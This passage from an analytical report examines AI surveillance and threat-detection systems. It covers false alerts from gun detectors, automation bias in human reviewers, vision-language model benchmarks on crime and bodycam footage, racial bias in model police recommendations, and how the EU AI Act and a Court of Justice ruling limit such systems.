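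No independent test of either company's miss rate or false positive rate is publicly known. In 2025 Marlow and Marc Zimmerman, who studies firearm injury prevention at the University of Michigan, told CNN that no data showed that gun detection software prevents school shootings. Zimmerman still saw little reason not to use it if a school could afford it. They spoke before the Kenwood incident, in which a false alert put students in danger.

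*Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where an AI detection system identified six real firearms. Finding six guns in schools is a serious benefit, but it must be weighed against the system's false alerts and misses.

### Why reviewers accept or dismiss too much

Supporters of threat scoring often respond to concerns about errors by saying that a person makes the final decision, and EU law requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Experiments in other fields suggest that this person can fail in two ways.

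Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion, may weaken the human check. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers planted 12 wrong suggestions among the last 40 scans. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The effect on gun reviewers may be smaller, because choosing among several grades of suspicion is subtler than telling a gun from a crisp packet, but they too receive a picture with the machine's answer already marked.

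In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A single briefing on a new alarm system may therefore not be enough to prevent overreliance.

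The other danger is that reviewers stop expecting a real threat. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that such misses largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer, which suggests that many were hasty responses. Later experiments found that the problem persisted in harder searches.

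Fewer than one in 100 of the alerts that Baltimore County's central reviewers see needs the police, which is about as rare as the rarest targets in the tests by Wolfe's team. For Omnilert's own staff, it is fewer than one in 2,500. The reviewers have an easier task than Wolfe's volunteers because the software shows them where to look. They also know that dismissing a real gun could lead to deaths, which may explain why they forward so many harmless objects. The number of real guns they dismiss is unknown.

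### Checks in sequence and side by side

Adding reviewers can reduce false alarms or increase them, depending on who can call the police. Suppose that each of two reviewers wrongly accepts 5% of harmless images, and that police come only if both accept. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of harmless images bring the police. But the two together also miss more real guns, nearly 10% of them if each reviewer dismisses 5%.

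Two reviewers can't easily make independent judgments when they look at the same enlarged picture, because whatever misled the first may mislead the second. At Kenwood, however, the second group caught the error.

But the 15 recipients of the alert were not all links in one chain. Several could set off a police response on their own. If each of 15 people had a 1% chance of overlooking a cancellation and calling the police, the chance that at least one would do so is

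$$1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 0.14$$

or about one cancelled alert in seven. The real chance must be far lower, since the district has handled thousands of alerts, but with that many alerts even a chance of one in several thousand can lead to an armed response. The inspector general's advice to reconsider the number of recipients addresses this directly.

A human check filters out errors when the reviewer has information that the software lacked and when everyone else stops acting on an alarm that the reviewer has dismissed. Earlier footage might have shown Allen eating from the bag, and someone at the Florida school could have said who was carrying a clarinet. Gathering this information takes time, which conflicts with a promise to respond within 20 seconds. A school could lock its doors at once and wait for confirmation before sending armed officers, although lockdowns frighten children.

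Reviewers who see only the software's picture and its score are more likely to pass on its errors. Correctly cancelling an alert does little good if the original stays open on other people's phones. The cancellation should replace the alert on every screen and reach the police dispatcher, who can then question a later call about the same object.

Reviewers also need feedback on whether they were right. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Schools could similarly mix recorded images of real guns into reviewers' practice sessions, away from the live alert system. The results would also let districts estimate how many real guns their reviewers dismiss.

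## Vision-language models asked to judge surveillance footage

The software that flagged a clarinet in Florida looks for one kind of object. A vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images or video in words, can in principle also consider where the boy is and what the people around him are doing. It is easier to redirect, because its operator can ask a new question, such as whether anyone is aiming a rifle. Mannheim's stick-figure software would need new training to recognise a raised rifle.

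This flexibility makes alerts harder to check. Staff can replay a video to see whether somebody kicked, but if the model was asked whether a scene looks threatening, its answer depends on what it treats as a threat, which staff may not know.

### VESSI: three questions about every frame

In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models as an aid to police investigators. They used 950 videos from UCF-Crime, a public collection of surveillance footage, in 13 categories such as fighting, robbery and arson. They took one frame per second and asked the model three questions about each frame. For a fighting video, they asked whether the model saw an act of fighting, whether the frame showed something that could be interpreted as fighting, and whether a human observer could reasonably conclude that it showed fighting or its consequences.

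The model had to answer yes or no, and any other answer counted as unclear and raised no alert. A log recorded the frame, its time in the video, the question, the answer and a confidence score. To compute the score, the software averaged the probability of the model's most likely next word, or piece of a word, at each step of the answer. The score therefore measures how probable the model's wording was, not how likely a crime was. Frames with a yes answer and a score above a threshold went on a shortlist for an officer.

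To count errors, the researchers checked 5,909 frames from 65 of the crime videos by hand. They also ran the models on 50 normal videos, asking about all 13 crimes each time.

| Model | Frames showing the crime that it flagged | Other frames of crime videos that it flagged | Frames of normal videos that it flagged, per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6.4% | 0.07% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 1.4% |
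| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 17% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 42% |

InstructBLIP detected nearly everything because it almost always answered yes. Qwen2.5-VL was the most selective, and the study ranks it first. It flagged at least one frame in 67% of the crime videos, though not necessarily a frame that showed the crime. It flagged far more of the fighting videos (87%) than the shooting videos (23%), perhaps because a gunshot can fall between two sampled frames.

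At a false positive rate of 0.07%, Qwen2.5-VL would wrongly flag about 60 frames a day for each question if a camera were sampled once a second, which produces 86,400 frames a day. It would wrongly flag nearly 800 if the operator asked about all 13 crimes. If the camera recorded one minute-long fight a month, the question about fighting would produce about 15 correct flagged frames that month and 1,800 false ones at these rates. Merging neighbouring flagged frames into one alert would greatly reduce the number of false alerts, since the false answers were concentrated in a few videos. For any one wording of the questions, at most about ten of the 50 normal videos, on average, had a frame flagged.

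### What VESSI leaves open about live use

VESSI asked about fighting only in videos from the fighting category, so the models were told what to look for. A live operator does not know which crime is coming, and asking about all of them takes time. Qwen2.5-VL needed about 0.145 seconds per answer, so 13 questions about one frame would take 1.9 seconds, and the workstation would fall behind a single camera unless it processed questions in batches.

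The threshold would not work on live footage either. The researchers set it at the tenth-highest confidence among each model's yes answers, which can't be known until the model has processed all the footage. For an investigator with a fixed set of recordings, the threshold gives a convenient shortlist of about ten frames. But the error rates in the table count every yes, including those below the threshold, so they don't show how many of the shortlisted frames were correctly flagged.

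The study reports that Qwen2.5-VL reduced review time by more than 85%. That figure compares the model's processing time with the videos' running time and excludes the time officers spend checking flagged frames. The models also judged each frame separately, so they could not use movement between frames to tell whether a raised arm was part of a punch or a wave.

The wording of the question mattered a lot. LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for 80% of the hand-checked frames when asked the second question. All four models are small enough to run on one workstation, and stronger ones are now available, so these error rates are not the method's limit. Cavasin and colleagues present the system as a way to sort footage for human review. Their evidence supports that use better than live alerts.

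### What the benchmarks measure

UCF-Crime is also the standard benchmark for anomaly detection. According to *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026), 1,610 of its 1,900 videos are for training and have one label for the whole video. The other 290 are for testing and have labels for individual frames. Some researchers, as in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2025), cut the videos into clips and give each clip the label of its source video, so a clip of a quiet shop five minutes before a robbery can be labelled abnormal.

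Frame labels can be inconsistent because annotators must decide when an event ends. One annotator might end a robbery when the robber leaves the shop, and another when the shopkeeper gets up. *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) proposes scoring software against several independent rounds of annotation and averaging the results.

The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the same measure as the AUROC in the Bangkok test. The curve plots the share of abnormal frames detected against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Guessing gives an area of 50%. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *PARSEE-VAD*, compare published methods, including some that use only the footage available up to each moment, as a live system must. These are the best results they list:

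| Benchmark | Best AUC, any method | Best AUC, live methods |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | 88.96% | 87.29% |
| XD-Violence (includes film scenes) | 95.74% | 93.00% |
| MSAD | 90.55% | 90.55% |
| UBnormal (synthetic scenes) | 76.46% | 71.62% |

The live results for XD-Violence and MSAD come from PARSEE-VAD itself, which uses a general vision-language model without training it on surveillance footage. Every two seconds, the software prompts the model to judge whether the scene is abnormal and whether anything is visibly happening. If both answers lean towards yes, it adds questions about forceful contact between people and, in some cases, about objects or vehicles. It puts each question twice with the answer options swapped, because an option's position tends to bias a model's answer. Getting results this good from a general model without special training is an advance on the systems in Paris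 and Mannheim.

Progress on UCF-Crime has slowed. *MemoVAD* (2026) lists an AUC of 77.92% for the original 2018 method and 88.02% for the best 2024 method, which is less than a percentage point below the current best. The choice of model still makes a large difference. *AiSearch* (2026), which describes a tool for searching video in plain language, reports results from 47% to 82% for the models it tested on UCF-Crime.

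### From a high AUC to thousands of false alerts

An AUC of 89% means that a random abnormal frame outscores a random normal one 89% of the time. To turn this into alerts, assume again that the scores of normal and abnormal frames form two bell curves of the same width. An AUC of 89% then puts the peaks about 1.73 standard deviations apart. For one camera scored once a second, that gives:

| False positive rate | Abnormal frames detected | Normal frames flagged per camera per day |
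|---|---|---|
| 33% | 90% | 28,100 |
| 10% | 67% | 8,640 |
| 1% | 28% | 864 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 86 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 9 |

If software merged every ten of these frames into one alert, the 1% row would mean about 86 false alerts per camera per day, or 69,000 across 800 cameras, the number in the Paris trial. An operator could raise the threshold and still catch many events, since one flagged frame can draw attention to a long fight. But frames from the same fight look alike, so a model that misses one is likely to miss others.

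The AUC stays high throughout because it does not depend on how rare abnormal frames are. *MuST-VAD* (2026) therefore also reports average precision, which summarises the share of flagged frames that are actually abnormal. That share depends on how common abnormal frames are in the test footage. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts 140 abnormal videos among the 290 in the UCF-Crime test set, a far higher proportion than a town's cameras would record.

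Song and Lee (2026), in *Look Inside Each Video*, found a more fundamental problem. The benchmark pools frames from all the videos, so most comparisons are between frames from different videos. If $w$ is the share of abnormal–normal pairs that come from the same video, then

$$\text{AUC} = w \cdot \text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-w) \cdot \text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

On UCF-Crime, $w$ is 0.388%. Software that located every event perfectly would therefore have an AUC at most 0.2 percentage points higher than software that guessed when events happened, if both were equally good at comparing frames from different videos. Song and Lee confirmed this by training a model that gave every frame in a video the same score. The model could not locate events within a video, yet its AUC was 81.4%, higher than that of the original 2018 method.

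A surveillance camera in effect produces one endless video, and its operator needs to know when something happens. The standard measure gives almost no weight to timing. A model could raise its score by learning that videos from petrol stations at night often contain robberies, without recognising a robbery.

Models can also perform worse on new cameras. In Rashidi's audit, the model with the best average on familiar scenes had the largest drop in performance on unfamiliar ones. In one case its AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.350, which is worse than guessing. Vision-language models may cope better because they do not have to learn each scene first, but nobody has shown this with a published count of alerts from a working camera network.

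### Police bodycams: wrong about basic details

Police could also use these models to search body-camera recordings, most of which nobody watches. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from public body-camera recordings. Thirty-three students annotated clips from 185 hours of footage from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help.

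Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that the best of 12 models correctly identified what was happening in a one-minute clip about 77% of the time, and the worst 11%. Drawn weapons were among the hardest things to identify. The researchers attribute the errors to training on staged, well-lit video, since bodycam footage is grainy and shakes as the officer moves.

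The models named in the article, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better. The team did not test the specialised products that police departments buy. Chung told Princeton Engineering that even 95% accuracy would not be good enough for deployment. That standard seems too strict for a tool that only suggests which recordings to watch, but it is reasonable for one that writes the official record.

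### Calling the police about a doorbell clip

In an early experiment, *As an AI Language Model, “Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police”* (2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet on frames from 928 clips that owners of Amazon's Ring home cameras had shared online. It asked the models whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. Human annotators had labeled 39% of the clips as showing a theft or break-in.

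Gemini never identified a crime, but it recommended calling the police for 46% of the clips. When the annotators saw no crime in a clip, GPT-4 recommended calling the police 12% of the time, Gemini 39% and Claude 43%. Such clips accounted for about half of Gemini's police recommendations and nearly 60% of Claude's. Some of these recommendations may have been sensible, since a stranger who runs away from a front door at night can be worth reporting. Claude and GPT-4 gave different kinds of answer for 77% of the clips, so the outcome depended heavily on which model a camera owner used. GPT-4's rates are less certain because it refused to answer the police question about 80% of the time.

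With other factors held constant, the models were 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to recommend calling the police when a clip was filmed at night. Darker skin did not make that recommendation more likely. GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often in neighbourhoods with more white residents, after the researchers controlled for the type of activity and other factors, although the models were not told where the clips came from. The models may have picked up clues from the houses and streets, or the clips may have differed in ways the annotations did not capture.

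All three models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The method is still useful because it tests a decision on real footage, and it revealed a bias that a test of skin colour alone would have missed.

### Newer tests of race and dress

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models on questions about 1,505 photographs of faces. Nine of the questions concerned law enforcement, such as whether the person looked suspicious or was likely to pose a security threat. Nobody can answer these from a face, so the correct response to nearly all of them was "cannot tell". GPT-5.2 responded correctly to the law enforcement questions 86% of the time and Llama 3.2 Vision 7%. The wrong responses include guesses that a person is harmless, which would not raise an alert.

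Rates of adverse answers to these questions differed between racial groups by an average of only 2.1 percentage points. As with the Met's false matches, a small gap can still be a large ratio. On health questions, one model gave adverse answers for 0.9% of Black faces and 0.1% of Asian faces, a ratio of nine to one. Khazaie and colleagues did not publish significance tests, so some of these differences could be due to chance. They also used cropped faces, so their results cannot show whether clothing or surroundings change a model's answers.

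Evidence on how clothing affects these models' judgments comes mainly from a different task, guessing people's occupations. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes models that linked turbans and headscarves to farming and housework. One model took a picture of an African man for a police mugshot and used that to justify the label "Criminal". A direct test for surveillance would compare the alerts a model produces when the same actor performs the same action in different clothes and on different streets.

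### Can anyone rely on the written reasons?

One argument for these models is that they can give an operator written reasons as well as a yes-or-no answer. A model might note, for example, that a man climbing through a window is wearing a locksmith's uniform. R Street's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* (2025), a policy study in favour of AI review, argues that with human oversight it can find critical evidence that people would otherwise overlook. Searchable logs would help defendants and complainants as well as the police, since they would make footage of an officer's misconduct easier to find.

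The model also generates the reason it gives for a verdict, and that reason may not describe what produced the verdict. In the Ring experiment, Gemini used phrases such as "casing the property" more often for neighbourhoods where most residents were not white, while GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers and high-visibility vests more often in mostly white ones. These phrases may partly reflect real differences between the clips, but an officer who read only the explanation could not tell a good observation from a stereotype. In FairLens, a model that answered 88% of multiple-choice questions correctly still gave biased free-text answers 10% of the time.

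*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested how well three models from 2026 and the paper's own system, which combines several models, could describe 27 British bodycam recordings in writing. The combined system did best on most measures, but the recordings did not support 13.6% of the events it reported, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. Such a misattribution could make an officer's threat look like a suspect's. The sample is small and consists mostly of high-profile incidents released by news outlets, so results on ordinary patrol footage could be better or worse.

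A reason is most useful when a person can check it. A reviewer can verify "he is holding a crowbar at 14:02" in seconds but has no way to verify "he looks nervous". VESSI does not require reasons, but its log links each answer to a frame and a time. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) presents software with a searchable log that describes bodycam footage in 30-second windows. The model must examine a window's video again before the software may cite it in answer to an officer's question. This should catch errors in the stored descriptions, but the same model may repeat its mistake, so an officer still needs to watch the clip.

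### Spot audits of AI cameras

Logs can also help control the people who run the cameras. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a system of unannounced audits that Yusaku Fujii of Gunma University in Japan has proposed for streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously. Before any AI output leaves a town's system, the operator must declare which cameras and period it covers and what it is for. An independent Recorder checks the declaration against the legal rules and enters its decision in a tamper-resistant ledger. The Recorder cannot see the footage or the output, which protects privacy but prevents it from detecting a false declaration.

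Suppose an operator asks for footage to find a missing child and uses it to follow a journalist. The Recorder would approve the request. An auditor who later compared the declaration with what the operator actually released could discover the lie, and the operator could face fines, prosecution and public exposure. Fujii's condition for deterrence is that the expected penalty should exceed the benefit of misuse:

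$$\text{probability of being caught} \times \text{penalty} > \text{benefit}$$

If audits caught 2% of misuses and each misuse was worth €10,000 to the operator, the penalty would have to exceed €500,000. Fujii does not set a minimum audit rate and would adjust both the audit rate and the penalty with experience.

Fujii acknowledges gaps in the proposal. An operator who gets around the system leaves no record to audit, and the operators could come to control the Recorder. If a town adopts discriminatory rules, the system may enforce them faithfully. The audits would check how operators use the AI's output, not whether it is correct. A town that wanted to know what share of its alerts were false would need auditors to compare a random sample of alerts with the video.

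Fujii also sets a demanding standard for public consent. Residents must say that they accept the system because it has benefited them or done them no harm, and they must not have changed their routes or stopped attending assemblies because of it. In an earlier experiment with 11 cameras on streetlight poles, residents gave positive opinions, but Fujii did not measure whether anyone had started to avoid the street.

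## Legal limits in the European Union

The European Union regulates threat scoring mainly through the AI Act, a 2024 law that classifies AI systems by their purpose. The Act bans a few uses and sets requirements for a longer list of "high-risk" uses. It does not cap the false positive rate or false alert share for any of them.

### What the Act bans

Article 5 of the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), contains four bans relevant to scoring people from video.

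EU law bans using AI to predict, based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics, whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their reliability, behaviour or movements. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. Many cases will therefore depend on whether the prediction was based solely on profiling or personality traits, or also on other evidence.

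The EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the way a person moves. The Act bans it only in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, such as when it is used on airport passengers or people crossing a square, emotion recognition is classed as high-risk but not banned.

A third ban covers software that uses biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include dangerousness or nervousness.

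Finally, police may not use real-time remote biometric identification, such as live face matching, in publicly accessible spaces, except for three purposes:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects or offenders in serious crimes on a fixed list, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

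A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass its own law. Police then need permission from a judge or an independent authority for each use, although in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours.

These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets them, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

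### The high-risk lists

Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses. The biometrics list includes remote identification and emotion recognition. The law enforcement list includes polygraphs and similar tools, assessments of a person's risk of offending that are not based solely on profiling, and profiling during criminal investigations. The migration and border control list includes polygraphs, assessments of whether a person poses a security, health or irregular migration risk, and systems that detect, recognise or identify people.

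A provider, the company or body that develops a system or puts it on the market, can exempt the system from the high-risk rules if it judges that the system performs only a minor task, such as sorting files. A provider can't exempt a system that profiles people.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement does not change a system's classification. This contradicts a defence often made by developers of border systems, that their score is only one input and a guard makes the decision. Under the draft, a provider also could not avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess the parts together. That would matter for a design like TRESSPASS, in which one component tracks travellers and another assigns the risk.

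The draft dates from May 2026. The Commission extended the consultation on it to July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

### Duties, exceptions and dates

High-risk systems are legal if their providers and users meet certain duties. Several of these are weaker for police, migration and border authorities.

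| Duty | General rule | Police, migration and border authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The provider must reach an "appropriate" level and state the figures in the instructions for use | The same, but the instructions stay out of the EU database |
| Testing | The provider must test the system before release, against measures and thresholds set in advance | In an emergency, police may use a system that has not passed its conformity check and request permission during or after use |
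| Human oversight | Staff must be able to understand, override and stop the system, and two people must separately confirm a remote biometric match | EU or national law may waive the two-person check |
| Impact assessment | Public bodies must assess beforehand who could be harmed and how | The same |
| Registration | Providers and public bodies must register the system in a public database | They register in a section closed to the public |

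The Act does not apply at all to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The accuracy duty is less demanding than it sounds, because a vendor could declare a high AUC or 99% accuracy and a police force could still receive almost nothing but false alerts. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* calls the accuracy conditions vague, but suggests that the Act could be read as requiring providers to warn users about the false positives that low base rates cause. Such a warning would help, but a provider often won't know the base rate at a particular station or square. The user would have to estimate it, and could sensibly do so in the impact assessment.

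The high-risk duties were due to take effect for the Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force that installs a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

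The same amendments let authorities reuse parts of their data protection assessments in the impact assessment. They also allow users of AI systems, as well as providers, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. That could help police find out whether false matches mostly affect one group, which cannot be determined from the Metropolitan Police's records.

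### A deception score at a border

Software like iBorderCtrl, which scored travellers' faces for signs of deceit, would count as high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses a traveller's answers and behaviour during an interview and shows the border guard a credibility indicator. It considers such tools high-risk even when the guard makes the final decision, because the guard may rely on them too much.

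The ban on emotion recognition does not apply, since the traveller is not at work or school. The ban on live identification does not apply either, because the software assesses credibility rather than identifying the traveller.

According to the draft, software that predicts criminal behaviour from a traveller's gaze or speech may fall under the ban on crime prediction. If it does not meet all the conditions of that ban, it may instead be high-risk. DHS's FAST project, which tried to detect "malintent", would have been close to the line between these two categories. Developers have a reason to describe their product as a lie detector, because a system that used eye movements to detect lies would be legal, while one that used the same movements to predict crimes might be banned.

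The classification does not depend on whether lies show in the face. The testing duty could be a stronger safeguard if regulators require tests on travellers whose honesty has been independently established.

### A movement score in a border hall

Under the EU's AI Act, software that scores individual travellers on how they walk and sends some to a stricter check would be high-risk, because it assesses the risk a person poses. The provider could not use the exemption for minor tasks, because the score profiles the traveller. If the software inferred hostile intentions from the way people move, it could also count as emotion recognition, which the Act defines broadly.

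The score might even be banned. If its purpose is to predict crime and the only evidence is how a person walked, it seems to fit the ban on crime prediction quite well, since turning round in a hall is not a verifiable fact linked to a crime. A score for irregular migration is harder to classify, because the European Commission treats migration risk as a high-risk use, but unauthorised entry is a crime in some EU countries. The draft also warns that ranking migrants over time by their behaviour or online activity may amount to social scoring, which the Act bans separately. TRESSPASS, which could combine movement with social media posts, would have had to consider this.

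Checks that apply equally to a whole group are outside this category. In the draft's example, an AI system flags an incoming flight as a health risk and the authorities test everyone on board. The TRESSPASS ethics report favoured this kind of approach.

The draft would class a system in a reception or detention centre as high-risk if it tracks identified people and alerts staff, but not if it detects only a crowd surge or a loud disturbance. The Greek camp system Centaur could belong in either category because the public description of its "behavioral analytics" is vague. The draft also classes surveillance towers as high-risk when they detect people so that border guards can respond, while the US Department of Homeland Security takes the opposite view of its own towers.

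### Stick figures in a square

The fight detection software in Mannheim and Hamburg is probably neither banned nor high-risk. The European Commission lists the detection of unusual behaviour or movements, such as running, raised arms or "a fighting stance", among police uses that are generally not high-risk. The Commission reasons that such software detects potentially unlawful behaviour and does not identify anyone. The same list includes the detection of weapons and suspicious parcels, so most of the events in the French trial would also fall outside the high-risk category.

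This reasoning fits poorly with the rest of the draft, which describes profiling as evaluating a person's characteristics or behaviour patterns, and counts a risk flag on an individual traveller as profiling. An alert that someone in a square may be about to attack also evaluates behaviour, and the person can usually be identified from the video. The Commission could argue that a kick is an event, while a risk flag is a prediction about a person. That distinction works for a kick but is weaker for a fighting stance, which matters to the police mainly because of what may happen next.

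Emotion recognition is a second source of doubt. According to the draft, software that identifies anger or aggressiveness in a crowd is high-risk, even if it is used only to predict where trouble may occur. An operator of a vision-language model could make the system high-risk by changing the question from "is anyone fighting?" to "does anyone look aggressive?" Under the Act, a user who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties, but a control room might not realise that a new question had this effect.

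If the final guidelines keep this exemption, the Act will not require accuracy figures, an impact assessment or registration for this type of system, even though about 99% of its alerts in Hamburg were useless. Any such requirement would have to come from data protection law or national law, as the evaluation of the French trial did.

### Live face matching

The Act bans police from using live face matching in the street except for the three permitted purposes, and it classes the permitted uses as high-risk. London's police would have to make major changes to comply. More than half of the people the Metropolitan Police arrested after face matches in 2024–25 were wanted by the courts. Under the Act, police could not put someone on a live watchlist for missing a court date over a minor theft, or to check routinely whether a registered sex offender was obeying court conditions.

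Whether the ban applies depends on location as well as purpose. The European Commission does not consider an airport's passport control area publicly accessible, so the ban does not apply there. It does apply in the airport's common areas and normally in the street leading to a border crossing. Face matching could be equally accurate in both parts of the airport, but a false match may have worse consequences at passport control, where a guard can refuse the traveller entry.

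The meaning of "remote" is also uncertain. Identification is remote only if people do not actively take part in it, and signs alone do not make them active participants. But the draft describes a fenced area in a city square during a major event, where visitors must stand in a marked zone and face a scanner that compares them with a watchlist of terrorism suspects. The Commission considers this active involvement, so the scanner would not count as remote identification. People at the fence know what is happening and can turn back, but those who live or work inside it have little choice. Police could also use the same reasoning to put scanners at the entrances to many public events.

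Searching recorded footage is not banned. Police generally need authorisation to search footage for a particular suspect, but not for the first attempt to identify an unknown one.

### The Court of Justice's passenger-data ruling

The Court of Justice considered automated screening of travellers before the AI Act. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to national passenger information units. These units automatically compare the data with police databases and preset criteria, such as suspicious travel patterns, to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive.

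In June 2022 the Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Member states may not screen all flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Without such a threat, they must limit screening to routes or airports for which they have specific indications. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* explains that the Court also set limits on the software. Authorities must fix the criteria in advance, so they may not use self-learning systems that could change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. The Court also objected to systems so opaque that a passenger could not effectively challenge the result.

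A person must review every automated match before the unit passes it to the police. The unit may not pass on a match without reasonable suspicion or if the result appears discriminatory. A passenger who learns of the check must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the software work to decide whether to go to court, but the authorities need not disclose the criteria themselves.

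The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers had rejected at least five out of six people whom the automated processing had flagged. At least 83% of the alerts were therefore false, and the real share could be higher, because some of the people whose flags the reviewers upheld may also have been innocent. The Court treated this as a reason to insist on human review. According to the travel surveillance study, the Court did not deal with the cause, which is the low base rate. By its estimate, such screening could produce about 500,000 false positives a year in the EU even with 99.9% accuracy. Human review can remove many of them before anyone stops a passenger, but the state will still have examined the records of hundreds of thousands of innocent people.

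The ruling does not directly govern cameras, because its ban on self-learning systems comes from a directive that requires criteria to be set in advance. But the Court also relied on the rights to privacy, data protection and an effective remedy, which also apply to video.

The passenger-data ruling's technical requirements would be easier for some video systems to meet than others. Milbredt and Rudolph's movement detector uses a fixed formula and published limits, so a traveller could learn why it flagged them. A neural network that stops learning before deployment also has fixed weights, so its criteria would not change by themselves. But no one can read those weights as criteria, and the traveller would still have trouble challenging the result. The AI Act does not ban police from using self-learning systems, so the ruling is stricter on this point.

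Human review is also harder to apply to video than to passenger data. A reviewer at a passenger information unit can check a name match against a date of birth before the passenger notices anything. An officer can check a face match too, but often only by stopping the person, as happened to Shaun Thompson in London. With a deception score, there may be nothing to check, so human review would formally meet the Court's requirement but catch few errors.

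### How many false alarms would travellers accept?

For the travel surveillance study, a research company also surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland in April 2023, half about air travel and half about sea travel. Respondents read a scenario in which software flagged some of a group of 200 passengers. Police then checked the flagged passengers' personal information and found zero to four real criminal threats and one to 30 false alarms, with the numbers varying at random. Respondents chose whether to prioritize finding threats or protecting innocent passengers' privacy.

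If a respondent who saw ten false alarms gave priority to finding threats, the researchers inferred that this person would accept more than ten. If the respondent chose privacy, they inferred a limit below ten. From all the answers they estimated how many false alarms people considered acceptable:

| | Acceptable false alarms per 200 passengers | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Air travel, all respondents | 25.8 | 12.9% |
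| Air travel, women | 29.4 | 14.7% |
| Air travel, men | 22.9 | 11.4% |
| Sea travel, all respondents | 22.1 | 11.1% |

By this standard, the simulated movement detector, with a false positive rate of 3.2%, would easily be acceptable. But the standard may not be workable, because the study estimates that a rate of about 13% would require some 140,000 manual checks a day on flights between the EU and other countries.

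There are good reasons not to take the figures literally. Someone weighing security against privacy should accept more false alarms when the system finds four criminals than when it finds none, but the number of real threats in the story made no significant difference to the answers. Many respondents may therefore have been expressing a general preference for security. The average estimate for air travel was also close to 30, the highest number anyone saw, so a wider range might have changed the result.

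The scenario was also mild and hypothetical. The reviewers in it never mistook an innocent passenger for a threat, and respondents may have imagined that false alarms happen to other people. Only 2.1% of respondents said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland, and trust in the police is high there. The survey is fair evidence that many Finns would tolerate a good deal of screening. But fundamental rights exist partly to protect people whom the majority does not have in mind, and the survey is much weaker evidence that people whom a system flags repeatedly would tolerate it.

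### Too many exceptions, or too many rules?

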